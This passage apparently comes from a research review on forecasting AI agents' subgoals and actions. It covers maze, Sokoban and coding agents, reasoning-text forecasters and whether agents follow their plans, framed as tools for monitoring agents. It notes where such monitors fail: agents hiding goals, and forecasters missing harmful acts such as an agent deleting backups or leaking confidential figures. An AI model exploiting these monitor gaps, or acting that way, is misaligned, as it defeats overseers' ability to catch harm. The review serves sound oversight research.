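|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.3% | 72.1% | 73.2% | 90.1% |
| Medium | 64.1% | 71.5% | 70.4% | 88.0% |
| Hard | 62.5% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 88.8% |

On easy missions, the history removed 63% of the errors about the next victim but only 20% of those about the current goal. It helped more with the more distant target because it revealed the player's strategy. In one run, a player treated the critical victim in a room and left two others behind. The next room held only less seriously injured victims. The model gave a probability of about 0.9 that the next victim treated would be critical, and the player left the room without treating anyone.

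Zhang and colleagues argue that people's behaviour is noisy from move to move but looks more rational at a coarser level. Their comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the model without the history had almost no memory. A flat model given all 1,000 actions might have found the same strategy.

*Multi-Timescale Modeling of Human Behavior* (Basavaraj, Pyarelal and Carter, 2022) used recordings of 115 three-person teams. Its two models received the same two minutes of behaviour and forecast the next 30 seconds. Each model predicted the player's state a tenth of a second ahead, used that prediction as its next input, and repeated this 300 times. A second network then turned the states into eleven labels, such as "search room" and "open door".

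The flat model was a standard LSTM, a neural network with a memory that it updates at every step. In the other model, some parts of the memory updated every tenth of a second, some every second and some every ten seconds. It predicted 71.2% of the labels correctly, compared with 66.6% for the standard LSTM and 53.1% for always guessing the most common label. Corrected for that last baseline, the scores are 0.39 and 0.29. (The 74% in the paper's conclusion is the result for medics, one of three roles.)

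This is some evidence that slower-changing memory helps when a model has to build on its own predictions. But Basavaraj and colleagues average accuracy over all 30 seconds, so the results don't show whether the advantage grew as the model predicted further ahead. A player often keeps doing the same thing for many tenths of a second, so repeating the last observed label would have been a harder baseline to beat. The model works at several timescales, but its output doesn't include subgoals, so its success is better evidence for long memory than for forecasting subgoals.

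### Language models as observers

All of these models needed training data from the task, but a language model can attempt the same job from a written description. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) ran an early test at both levels, with 100 problems for each. In one task, the language model was given part of an agent's route towards one of two objects and had to predict whether the agent would next turn left, turn right or go forward. In the other, the agent had to find a key, go through a locked door and reach an object, and the language model had to identify which of these subgoals the agent was pursuing.

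GPT-4 identified the subgoal in 91% of cases without an example and in 96% with one. Ma and colleagues report the next-action scores only in a chart. Even with exact scores, the two tasks would not be directly comparable, because they used different routes and one asked about the present while the other asked about the future. The subgoal question was also fairly easy, because the three subgoals always came in the same order and a model could answer by checking whether the agent had already picked up the key and opened the door.

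In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave language models a harder test on four standard planning problems, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model received the rules, the starting situation, a list of possible final goals (about 14 on average) and some of the agent's actions. It gave every goal a probability, and its answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest probability, alone or tied.

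The language models were compared with a program that uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The program favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks among the observed actions. The table shows how often each observer was correct.

| Share of actions seen | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% | 3.0% |
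| 30% | 59.4% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 31.9% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 6.8% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 21.2% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, made good use of additional actions, while GPT-4o's final score was close to its first. The high scores at 10% are partly due to hedging, or naming several possible goals. At that point GPT-OSS named an average of 4.9 goals, compared with 1.3 for the landmark program. On average, only 27.6% of the goals in its answer were correct, compared with 39.4% for the program. A drop in hedging also helps to explain why GPT-5.4 got worse between 10% and 30%, as the average number of goals it named fell from 4.6 to 2.0.

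It is less clear why GPT-OSS beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time. GPT-OSS generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, and GPT-5.4 only about 1,200, so GPT-OSS may have reasoned more before answering. But Qwen generated even more tokens and often returned no answer, so length alone was not enough.

The prompt may have led the models to perform below their ability. It did not mention that actions might be missing, and some models treated the gaps as errors in the plan. The models also had to give probabilities before explanations, and Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether the reverse order would help. They found that GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its probabilities, so such explanations may be an unreliable way to check a forecast.

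Gusmão and colleagues took their problems from a benchmark by Pereira and Meneguzzi, who had selected actions at random from the whole plan. "10% of actions" here therefore means a random 10%, not the first 10%, and even a short sample could include one of the last steps. The results show how well language models combine scattered evidence about a final goal, but they are little evidence of how early in a run the models could forecast the next subgoal.

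### What does not carry over to AI agents

Most of these experiments gave the observer a closed list of goals or labels, such as ten emergencies, nine warehouse items or eleven kinds of activity. None tested how an observer would handle an agent whose subgoal is not on the list.

People's goals are also unusually easy to infer when they move through space. A rescuer heading for a distant room has to cross the rooms in between, and each step rules out some destinations. A coding agent can open any file with a single command, so its earlier actions may give no sign of which file it will open. Its detours are also harder to interpret than a warehouse worker's, because an agent that reads an irrelevant file may be pursuing another subgoal or may have made a mistake.

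The planning programs, warehouse workers and rescuers had no reason to hide their goals. Anyone using similar methods to monitor an AI agent would need separate evidence that those methods still work when the agent has a reason to hide its goals.

Zhang and colleagues had only 66 missions at each level of difficulty, whereas a developer can run an AI agent thousands of times from the same starting point and record every command. These records would make it practical to give a flat model and a hierarchical one the same full history and compare how well they predict subgoals increasingly far ahead.

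None of the experiments scored harm, so they also don't show whether subgoal forecasts miss harmful actions. Some of their labels would not have distinguished harmful actions from harmless ones. For example, players in the missions that Basavaraj and colleagues studied had to take each victim to the treatment area for that type of injury, but the label "transport victim" is the same whether the player goes to the right area or the wrong one.

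## Experiments on trained AI agents

Researchers can record what an AI agent does and also read the intermediate results of its computation. Several studies have used these intermediate results, or large numbers of recorded runs, to test forecasters. In most of these studies, the forecasters predict something other than a subgoal, such as the agent's next action, the object it will pick up or the answer it will give, so the results are only indirect evidence about subgoal forecasting.

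### Actions, objects and places

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), an early test, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained one forecaster to predict three things about the same agents. The agents moved through mazes of 11 × 11 squares containing four objects and a subgoal square. An agent earned rewards for reaching the subgoal and for picking up its preferred object, but picking up any object ended the run. Some agents were blind, and others could see only the 5 × 5 squares around them, with or without a memory of what they had seen.

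The forecaster was a neural network that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained on the behaviour of 120 agents and tested on 120 others. It received the current state of the maze and up to two kinds of history: four complete runs by the same agent in other mazes, and the current run so far. It had to predict the agent's next action, which objects the agent would pick up by the end of the run, and how the agent would divide its remaining time among the squares, with more weight on the near future. The table shows its loss on the test agents (lower is better).

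| Target | No history | Earlier runs only | Current run only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Objects picked up | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Squares visited | 2.53 | 2.21 | 2.29 | 2.04 |

With both kinds of history, the loss fell by 61% for objects, 35% for actions and 19% for squares. The three losses have different scales, so these figures don't show that objects are the easiest to predict. A uniform guess among the five possible actions would have a loss of 1.61, assuming natural logarithms. For squares, even a perfect forecast would have a loss above zero, because the agent spreads its time over several of them.

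It is safer to compare how much each kind of history helps. The earlier runs alone account for 91% of the improvement in predicting objects, but only about two thirds for actions and squares. An agent's preferred object stays the same from run to run, so a few earlier runs are usually enough to identify it. The next action also depends on what the agent has already seen in this maze.

The object forecast included the subgoal square, so part of it predicted whether the agent would reach the subgoal before the run ended. But Rabinowitz and colleagues report a single loss for all five items, and the forecaster did not predict their order. They note that a forecaster of this kind could predict options or subgoals, but they did not build one that predicts a sequence of them.

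In some runs, the four objects changed places just as the agent reached the subgoal. If this happened outside the agent's field of view, its next action stayed the same, but its later path changed once it saw the new arrangement. The forecaster, which received the whole maze as input, reproduced this pattern, although it also predicted some immediate reaction to changes the agent could not see. An observer who knows more than the agent may therefore have to revise a forecast of the agent's later path without changing the prediction of its next action.

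### What the agent's own planning reveals

The maze forecaster used only outward behaviour. Chung and colleagues trained four agents to play Sokoban and tested whether an agent's internal computation helps to predict its next five moves. MuZero searches through possible sequences of moves in a learned model of the game before each action. Thinker also plans in a learned model, but has to learn how to plan. DRC has no such model, but it performs better with more time to compute, which suggests that it plans in a less visible way. The fourth agent, IMPALA, does not plan.

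Without MuZero's plan, the forecaster correctly predicted all of MuZero's next five actions 40% of the time. With the plan, which was the sequence of moves that MuZero's search had visited most often, it did so 87% of the time. If errors are independent, this is about 83% and 97% accuracy per action. MuZero searches again before every move and may change course, so the plan did not fully determine its actions. The gain for Thinker was similar, and access to the internal activations of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved predictions of those agents.

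MuZero's plan is a list of primitive actions, so this large gain did not come from a coarser description. If accuracy per action stayed the same, a forecast of twenty actions would be entirely correct 57% of the time with the plan and 3% without it. This extrapolation favours the plan, which covered only five steps, the only horizon Chung and colleagues tested. Still, it suggests that better information about an agent could improve a long forecast as much as merging its actions into subgoals.

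Chung and colleagues also tested event prediction by painting a random empty square blue and predicting whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. This target is less detailed than a sequence of moves, since many routes lead to the same square, but the square was not a subgoal because it had no effect on reward. The plans of MuZero and Thinker improved these predictions, while the internal activations of DRC and IMPALA did not. The researchers think the activations may have left out the square because it did not affect reward. The learned models that MuZero and Thinker used did represent it, because the researchers had trained those models to reproduce every feature of the game.

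An observer looking for signs of harm could run into the same problem. If an agent's training never rewarded it for keeping backups intact, its activations may contain little information about whether the folder it is about to delete holds backups.

For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers also ran a copy of the agent for five steps in a learned model of the game and gave the result to the forecaster. When the model was accurate, the forecasts were very good, and better than those based on the plans of MuZero and Thinker. One simulation was enough because the agents always took their most probable action. A language-model agent, whose choices are usually partly random, would need many simulations.

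The advantage of simulation depended on the quality of the learned model. Chung and colleagues made the model worse in three ways: by shrinking it, by making a quarter of the agent's moves fail at random, and by showing the agent's position inaccurately. Accuracy on the next five actions generally fell more for simulation than for plans, probably because an agent in a badly simulated game encounters positions unlike any in its training. A plan can still show what an agent will try to do even if the plan predicts the wrong result. The results for events were mixed. The two methods were also tested on different agents, with plans used only for MuZero and Thinker and simulation only for DRC and IMPALA.

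Most agents built on language models have no search tree for an observer to inspect. The nearest equivalent is the reasoning text that many models produce before they answer, but earlier research found that it can omit factors that influenced the answer. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) tested whether a trained forecaster can extract more information from this text than a language model that simply reads it.

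Levy and colleagues' forecaster received one question, the model's reasoning and its answer, and had to predict either the probability that the model would give the same answer if run again or how much the answer depended on each part of the question. For example, if the model gives an answer in 90% of runs, but in only 30% after the researchers delete one paragraph, that paragraph's dependence score is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9 = 0.67. The researchers obtained the correct values by running the model up to ten times on each version of a question.

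The forecaster started from a copy of the target model's weights and was trained on thousands of examples. For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, it was compared with two frontier models that received the same text but no training on the task. The scores are rank correlations with the correct values, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

| Forecaster | Same answer on a rerun | Dependence on each part |
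|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their results support this better for reruns than for dependence. With a second target model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, they also trained forecasters without the reasoning text, and the correlation fell from 0.568 to 0.316 for reruns but only from 0.723 to 0.714 for dependence. The forecaster's advantage on dependence may therefore come mostly from training on examples of how the model responds to deletions.

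The training did not carry over well to unfamiliar questions. Levy and colleagues trained a forecaster on two of their three sets of questions and tested it on the third. For reruns, the correlation was between 0.005 and 0.242. Some further training on the third set raised it to between 0.193 and 0.539. A frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was competitive on a related task, predicting whether a hint had changed the answer. It scored 0.768, compared with 0.732 for a forecaster trained directly on that task and 0.800 for one trained first on dependence.

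These forecasts are of answers rather than subgoals, and the target models took no actions in an environment. Levy and colleagues argue that the method suits any behaviour a program can label automatically, so it could be adapted to subgoals. Researchers could restart a coding agent ten times from the same point, use fixed rules to label the phase that follows each time, and train a forecaster to predict how often each phase follows. This would require very many runs and an environment that can be reset exactly.

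### Subgoals inside a flat model

A flat model may represent subgoals internally even though it has no explicit ones. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict what other agents would do next, without giving the networks those agents' goals. They then looked for the agents' subgoals in the networks' activations.

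The experiments used two environments. In the first, an agent in a 7 × 7 grid had to step on coloured squares in a set order. Each of the four possible subgoals was a particular sequence of two colours, and each task in the training data combined three subgoals. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach coloured areas by controlling its eight joints, and reaching each of the four colours was a subgoal. A shortest-route program produced the recordings for the grid, and a trained agent produced those for the robot task.

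The researchers used linear probes to look for subgoals in the grid network. A linear probe is a simple classifier that receives a network's activations at one layer and one moment, and here it predicted the observed agent's current subgoal. Its accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with 25% for a random guess among four subgoals. The probe also gave more probability to the correct subgoal as the network received more of the agent's behaviour. No observer could reach 100% accuracy, because an agent's actions may not yet reveal its new subgoal just after it switches.

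A probe shows that the information is there, not that the network's predictions depend on it. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore intervened on the activations. For each subgoal $g$ they trained a matrix $U^{(g)}$ that changes the activations $e$ at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)}e.$$

They left the network's own weights unchanged and used its predicted actions to control an agent. They switched on the matrices in the right order to make the agent complete sequences of subgoals that were in new orders and longer than any in the training data. The agent had a high success rate. This worked best near the middle of the network. A simple change to the activations was enough to select a subgoal, and the rest of the network produced the many small actions needed to reach it.

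The matrices required labelled subgoals. To do without labels, Kobayashi and colleagues added a second network, the metacontroller, which generates its own changes to the activations. It works from an internal code $z_t$, which it updates at each step:

$$z_t = \beta_t\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)z_{t-1}.$$

The metacontroller keeps its old code when $\beta_t$ is near 0 and replaces it with a new proposal $\tilde z_t$ when $\beta_t$ is near 1. The gate $\beta_t$ works much like the ending probability of an option. Training optimised the metacontroller to improve the action predictions, with a penalty for the information in its codes. In the example runs the researchers show, the gate stayed near 0 for most of the run and opened when the agent changed subgoal.

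This is a good result for finding subgoals in recordings, but the metacontroller received a summary of each complete run while learning to divide up the runs, so the result is not a forecast.

The result also depended on training the action predictor first and then freezing it. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and then kept the same code, so one option covered the whole run, which is the failure described earlier.

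The discovered codes steered the robot less reliably than the labelled matrices. In one test, inserting a code for "go to blue" partway through a run raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. In another, inserting a code for a colour that had never followed the previous colour in training raised the success rate from 10% to 24%. Kobayashi and colleagues consider these gains significant because the codes came from other layouts and from a noisy sampling procedure.

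These experiments make the distinction between flat and hierarchical models less clear, because the action predictor is flat by design but still carries something like the belief about subgoals that a hierarchical model computes explicitly. If a hierarchical model and a flat one perform equally well, both may be using subgoals, even though only one was designed to. An observer might also get both kinds of forecast from a single flat model, by using its output to predict actions and a probe to predict subgoals. The observer would still need labelled runs to train the probe, and Kobayashi and colleagues probed only for the current subgoal, not the next one.

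Both environments made subgoals unusually easy to find. Every task was a sequence of a few subgoals chosen by the designers, each subgoal was a place or a pair of places, and the recorded agents pursued them more or less directly. A coding agent, by contrast, may work towards two results at once or abandon one halfway, and there is no true list of its subgoals to check a probe against. The networks were also trained to predict the next observation as well as the next action, and in the grid, some failed to develop usable subgoal representations when observation prediction had very little weight. The researchers suspect that this effect was peculiar to their environment, and they caution that their setup was controlled.

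### How far ahead a useful forecast reaches

One study, *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), compares forecasts of different lengths for a language-model agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before each step, the agent proposed an action. A second language model, trained on recorded runs, predicted in prose what would happen next, and the agent could then keep or change its action.

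The researchers trained three versions of this forecaster. One described only the next observation, one summarised the run as far as the next subgoal, and one summarised the rest of the run. They tested the agent on ScienceWorld, a set of long tasks in a text-based simulation, and on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with the standard deviation over three repetitions.

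| Guidance given to the agent | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 ± 1.9 | 72.7 ± 0.6 |
| Next observation | 58.5 ± 1.7 | 73.1 ± 0.9 |
| Run up to the next subgoal | 67.6 ± 1.6 | 74.3 ± 2.1 |
| Whole of the remaining run | 65.6 ± 1.1 | 71.1 ± 2.1 |
| Advice once, before the task | 69.2 ± 1.9 | 74.3 ± 1.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a forecast should look several steps ahead and stop at a meaningful milestone. The evidence for looking several steps ahead is strong on ScienceWorld, where the subgoal version beat the next-observation version by nine percentage points. The subgoal version also led the whole-run version on both benchmarks, but their standard deviations overlap, so the evidence for stopping at a milestone is weaker. On ScienceWorld, the agent completed a slightly larger share of tasks in at least one of three attempts with the whole-run version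 (80.1% against 79.0%). Advice given once, before the task began, worked at least as well as a subgoal forecast made at every step.

These figures don't measure whether the forecasts were accurate. If the forecaster predicts that a search will find nothing, the agent may search somewhere else, so the forecast helps but doesn't come true. A vague or partly wrong forecast could also help by making the agent reconsider. The agent changed its proposed action in only about 16% to 25% of the steps with guidance, depending on the version and the benchmark.

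Wang and colleagues sampled 400 forecasts that had changed the agent's action and 400 that had not. A language model classified 76.8% of the first group and 29.0% of the second as warning of failure or lack of progress. The researchers therefore trained another forecaster that gives guidance only when it predicts trouble. To create its training data, they had a language model compare successful and failed runs of the same task and mark the steps where the failed runs began to go wrong. The model had to describe each problem using only what the agent had observed by then, to limit hindsight.

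With this forecaster, the agent completed 71.4% of ScienceWorld tasks and 75.0% of WebArena-Lite tasks. After further training that rewarded the forecaster when the agent succeeded, these rates rose to 78.9% and 80.4%. On ScienceWorld, the other versions received the same further training, and the warning forecaster still performed best. It also helped agents based on four other language models. This transfer is useful in practice, but it suggests that much of what the forecaster learned is about the environment and the mistakes agents commonly make there, rather than the habits of one particular agent.

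Unlike pure subgoal forecasts, this design gives the forecaster the exact action the agent is about to take, so it can respond to the means as well as the subgoal. But the training defines trouble as failure at the task. An agent that frees disk space by deleting backups has completed its task, so the forecaster would be unlikely to warn about it.

The comparison by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing whether subgoal forecasts remain more accurate than action forecasts over long horizons, but it measures the agent's success, not the forecasts' accuracy. None of the other four studies compares subgoal and action forecasts for a language-model agent at increasing horizons either. The prose forecaster already provides much of what such a test needs. Researchers could withhold its forecasts from the agent, let each run continue undisturbed, and check the predicted subgoals and actions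 against what the agent did five, twenty and a hundred steps later.

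## Recorded runs of language-model agents

The partly random choices of language-model agents limit any forecast that an observer makes before a run begins. If the possible runs have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, two independent runs match with probability $c = \sum_i p_i^2$. The best single guess is the most likely run, and its probability $p_{\max}$ satisfies

$$c \le p_{\max} \le \sqrt{c}.$$

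If two runs match 49% of the time, for example, even a forecaster who knows every probability exactly will name the right run only 49% to 70% of the time. The same limits apply whether the description of a run lists commands, tool names or subgoals. Repeated runs of one task can therefore show how much room there is for a good forecast at each level. (An observer who watches the run can do better, because each action rules out some continuations.)

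### Tool names and arguments

Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's email address and sending them a message, for a total of 1,140 runs. The models had ten simulated tools, which always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

On average, two runs had a similarity of 0.87 in their tool sequences, on the edit-distance score described earlier, and 0.69 in their arguments. For the second figure, Yagubyan lined up the runs by step number and divided the number of argument values that two calls had in common by the number that appeared in either call.

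This comparison drops detail but does not merge steps. Even as a result about detail, the gap between 0.87 for tool names and 0.69 for arguments is hard to interpret. Two calls can share arguments only if they use the same tool, so the argument score at any step cannot exceed the tool-name score. A model also chooses among only ten tool names, but it can word a search query or an email in countless ways. And the task often determines which tools are needed. An agent that has to find Alice's address and email her will almost certainly look up a contact and then send an email. Yagubyan lists the tools that each task requires, and a forecaster that copied this list would be the natural baseline for tool names.

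Lining up calls by step number widens the gap further. Suppose one run searches the inbox, calculates a total and writes a note. Another run lists the calendar first, then makes the same three calls with the same arguments. The tool sequences differ by one insertion, so their similarity is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. But the argument score compares the search with the calendar listing, the calculation with the search, and the note with the calculation. None of these pairs match, so the score is zero even though the three shared calls are identical. Yagubyan acknowledges that the argument score mixes the two kinds of difference.

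Consistency also depended on the model and the task. Tool similarity ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini, and argument similarity from 0.57 for GPT-4o to 0.81 for GPT-4.1-mini. Vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", lowered tool similarity from 0.89 to 0.79 and argument similarity from 0.72 to 0.52. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

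When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two calls 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could therefore check only those calls. But the easy tasks took 1.9 calls on average and the hard ones 3.0, so the first two calls made up most of a typical run. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence of where a run of a hundred actions would diverge.

### Whether differences in arguments matter

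Yagubyan describes the variation in arguments as benign because it had almost no correlation with success (0.12, not statistically significant). Tool similarity did predict success. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where their tool sequences were most consistent, and 61.2% where they were less consistent.

Both results depend on what counted as correct. A run had to use every required tool, give the key arguments values that matched certain patterns, and end with a response containing the expected information. A run that left out a required tool failed automatically, which helps explain why tool sequences predicted success. For the message to Alice, the rubric checked the address and whether the text mentioned 3pm, so an agent that added confidential sales figures would still have passed. The study therefore shows that differences in arguments rarely stopped an agent from completing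 these tasks, but not that those differences were harmless.

A later comparison also casts doubt on the result about success. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both of Yagubyan's scores on three models and three sets of longer tasks. They measured how often a task that the agent usually completed had a higher consistency score than one it usually failed; chance would give 0.5. Argument similarity predicted success better on average, at 0.729 against 0.674 for tool similarity. Which score predicted better varied between settings, and the argument score still included the effect of misaligned steps. Even so, an observer can't assume that differences in arguments are unimportant.

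### Comparing choices made in the same situation

A researcher can count the different action sequences an agent produces instead of measuring similarity. Yagubyan reports that Mehta (2026) found 2.0 to 4.2 distinct sequences per ten runs among agents that answered questions by searching for information. Yagubyan's own agents produced 1.6 to 3.3 distinct tool sequences.

The number of distinct sequences in a set of runs does not determine how predictable the agent is. An agent with two possible sequences could easily show both in ten runs, whether it follows one of them 90% of the time or each half the time. The best guess would be right 90% of the time in the first case but only half the time in the second.

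Ma and colleagues object that exact matching also treats two sequences as entirely different if one contains a single extra action. Lining up actions by position is a problem too, because the agent may face different situations at the fifth action of different runs. They therefore compare actions only where two runs reached the same state, which includes what the agent has learned or changed so far as well as what it currently observes. For each such state, they calculate the fraction of pairs of runs in which the agent took the same action with the same arguments.

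One example comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. In ten successful runs, an agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five runs began by looking around and five by going straight to the first countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs agreed on the first action, a consistency of 0.44. The runs continued to differ while the agent searched, but after reaching the second countertop, all ten took identical actions.

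Exact matching would have split these runs into several unrelated sequences. An observer who predicted "find the saltshaker, then take it to the cabinet" would have been right every time. The second countertop is a bottleneck of the kind described earlier. But Ma and colleagues chose this task as an illustration and showed only successful runs, so the example does not establish how common such bottlenecks are.

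They also tested the comparison without arguments. Across all nine combinations of model and task set, their score predicted success slightly better with arguments than without (0.811 against 0.794). The effect depended on how the tools divided up the work. In ALFWorld, "go to" made up 41% to 60% of all actions, and only its argument showed where the agent was going. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, ignoring arguments worked slightly better. Agents there used 173 to 227 different functions, whose names already distinguished most operations. The amount of information lost by dropping arguments therefore varies greatly between environments, and a pattern in tool names on one system may not carry over to another.

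On some simulated shopping tasks, agents behaved very similarly in every run but failed each time. Ma and colleagues suggest that this happened because shopping runs follow a fixed pattern of searching, opening a product, choosing options and buying. An agent that reliably makes the same mistake is easy to predict.

### From actions to phases

None of these measurements merges steps. To do that, a program has to decide which subtask each action belongs to.

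Liu, Chen and colleagues automated this for coding agents with Graphectory, which turns a run into a graph. The program first splits chained commands into their parts. Each distinct action becomes a node, and arrows lead from each action to the next. If the agent repeats an action, the path returns to the same node, forming a loop.

The program then assigns a phase to each action. Two of the researchers and the language model GPT-5 independently labelled each tool with the phases it could serve. If a tool serves only one phase, the program uses that phase. Otherwise, it checks whether the action involves a test file and whether the agent has already edited the application's code. It labels actions that fit no phase "general", then merges consecutive actions in the same phase.

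Liu, Chen and colleagues analysed 4,000 runs in this way. When agents fixed the bug, they often moved coherently from localization to patching to validation. Failed runs were more chaotic, with more repetition and backtracking. A forecaster that learned the usual sequence might therefore do worst on runs that were going wrong.

The rules for assigning phases also guarantee some of the order seen in the labelled runs. In the four-phase version that Liu, Dehghan and colleagues use, the first edit separates reproduction from validation, so reproduction can only come before patching and validation only after it, whatever the agent is trying to do. Correctly predicting that validation will come after the first patch is therefore no evidence of forecasting skill.

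In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) sorted the actions in 120 runs of three coding agents into eight categories, including exploring files, searching, generating a fix, running tests and explaining. They labelled actions by the known function of the tool where possible, and by hand otherwise. Running a test has the same label before and after a patch, so its position in the sequence adds information. They excluded the 8.3% of actions that fitted none of the categories, but a forecaster working during a run would have to handle such actions.

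### Do agents follow instructed plans?

If agents reliably followed the plan in their instructions, an observer could predict their subgoals from it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues tested whether agents follow the plan, using 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models and eight versions of the instructions. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. The standard plan was to navigate, reproduce, patch and validate.

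They measured compliance with three scores:

- coverage, the share of planned phases that occur at least once
- order, the largest number of phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases
- fidelity, the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined

Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of the coverage, order and fidelity scores. In one run, the agent wrote and ran tests (reproduction) in steps 1 to 4, looked for the faulty code (navigation) in steps 5 to 7, first edited the code at step 8 and first validated the edit at step 10. All four phases occurred, so coverage is 1. Reproduction, patching and validation began in the planned order, but navigation came too late, so the order score is 3/4. If nothing fell outside the plan, fidelity is 1 and overall compliance is $(1 \times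 0.75 \times 1)^{1/3} = 0.91$.

A compliance score of 0.91 is high for a run that began in the wrong order and failed to fix the bug. A forecaster who predicted N R P V would have scored zero on exact match. The metric also counts only the first occurrence of each phase, so an agent that patched and validated once can score the same as one that alternated between the two twenty times. The score therefore does not mean the plan is a 91% accurate forecast.

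The models differed considerably. The table shows average scores when the researchers repeated the standard plan to the agent every five steps. In each cell, the first figure is for bugs the agent fixed and the second for bugs it didn't.

| Model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
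| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.42 |

The scores for order are almost the same as those for coverage. Agents often left phases out but seldom did them in the wrong order, partly because the labels rule out most wrong orders. It is harder to predict which phases an agent will skip than the order in which it will do the rest.

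How closely an agent followed the plan depended on both the model and the bug. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Devstral-small carried out nearly every phase of the plan and also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan did not mention. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely. Under two other versions of the plan, it wrote tool calls in the wrong format in hundreds of runs, and these errors eventually ended the runs.

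Without a plan, each model followed its own usual steps. Devstral-small still mostly navigated the code, reproduced the bug, patched it and validated the patch. GPT-5 mini followed much the same sequence but often left out reproduction. The two DeepSeek models usually navigated and patched, skipping reproduction or validation. All four fixed fewer bugs than with the standard plan, although the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini.

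These habits can also override instructions. When told to patch before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small generally still reproduced it first. But the instructions had some effect. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently when given a plan that omitted only that phase than when given no plan. To predict an agent's subgoals, an observer would therefore need past runs of the same model with similar instructions, because neither the prompt nor the model's name would be enough alone.

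Regularities seen on familiar tasks may also weaken on harder ones. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, which is more difficult and has bugs that are less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. Average compliance fell by 13%. The DeepSeek models in particular spent more of their runs navigating and patching without reaching validation. The comparison covered only the 31 tasks that at least one model had solved under the standard plan, and it cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity.

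To check whether chance explained their findings, the researchers ran the standard plan three times. The repeats differed significantly in which bugs the agents fixed. Depending on the model, between 287 and 401 of the 497 bugs had the same outcome all three times. When the researchers analysed only these bugs, average compliance was almost unchanged. This supports the view that the differences between models and plans are not due to chance. Individual runs may still be unpredictable, because an agent could skip validation in a random 30% of runs and have the same average compliance every time.

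### Do agents follow their own plans?

A plan that an agent writes for itself might predict its behaviour better than a plan in its instructions, because it can reflect both the task and the agent's habits. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using three models and four sets of tasks: ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified, and the website-based Mind2Web and WebArena.

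The agent first chose a type of plan and wrote the steps. It then carried out the task in an ordinary loop of observing and acting, with the plan in its prompt but nothing to enforce it. A program matched the declared steps to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as kept only if every step it could check was matched in the declared order, though the agent could take extra actions in between.

Across the twelve combinations of model and task set, agents kept between 12.1% and 67.9% of their plans. The range of 22% to 45% in the paper's abstract covers only three of the task sets and leaves out the lowest results. Agents were much less likely to keep longer plans. The table gives the percentage of plans that Qwen3.6-35B kept, by the number of steps it had declared.

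| Task set | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
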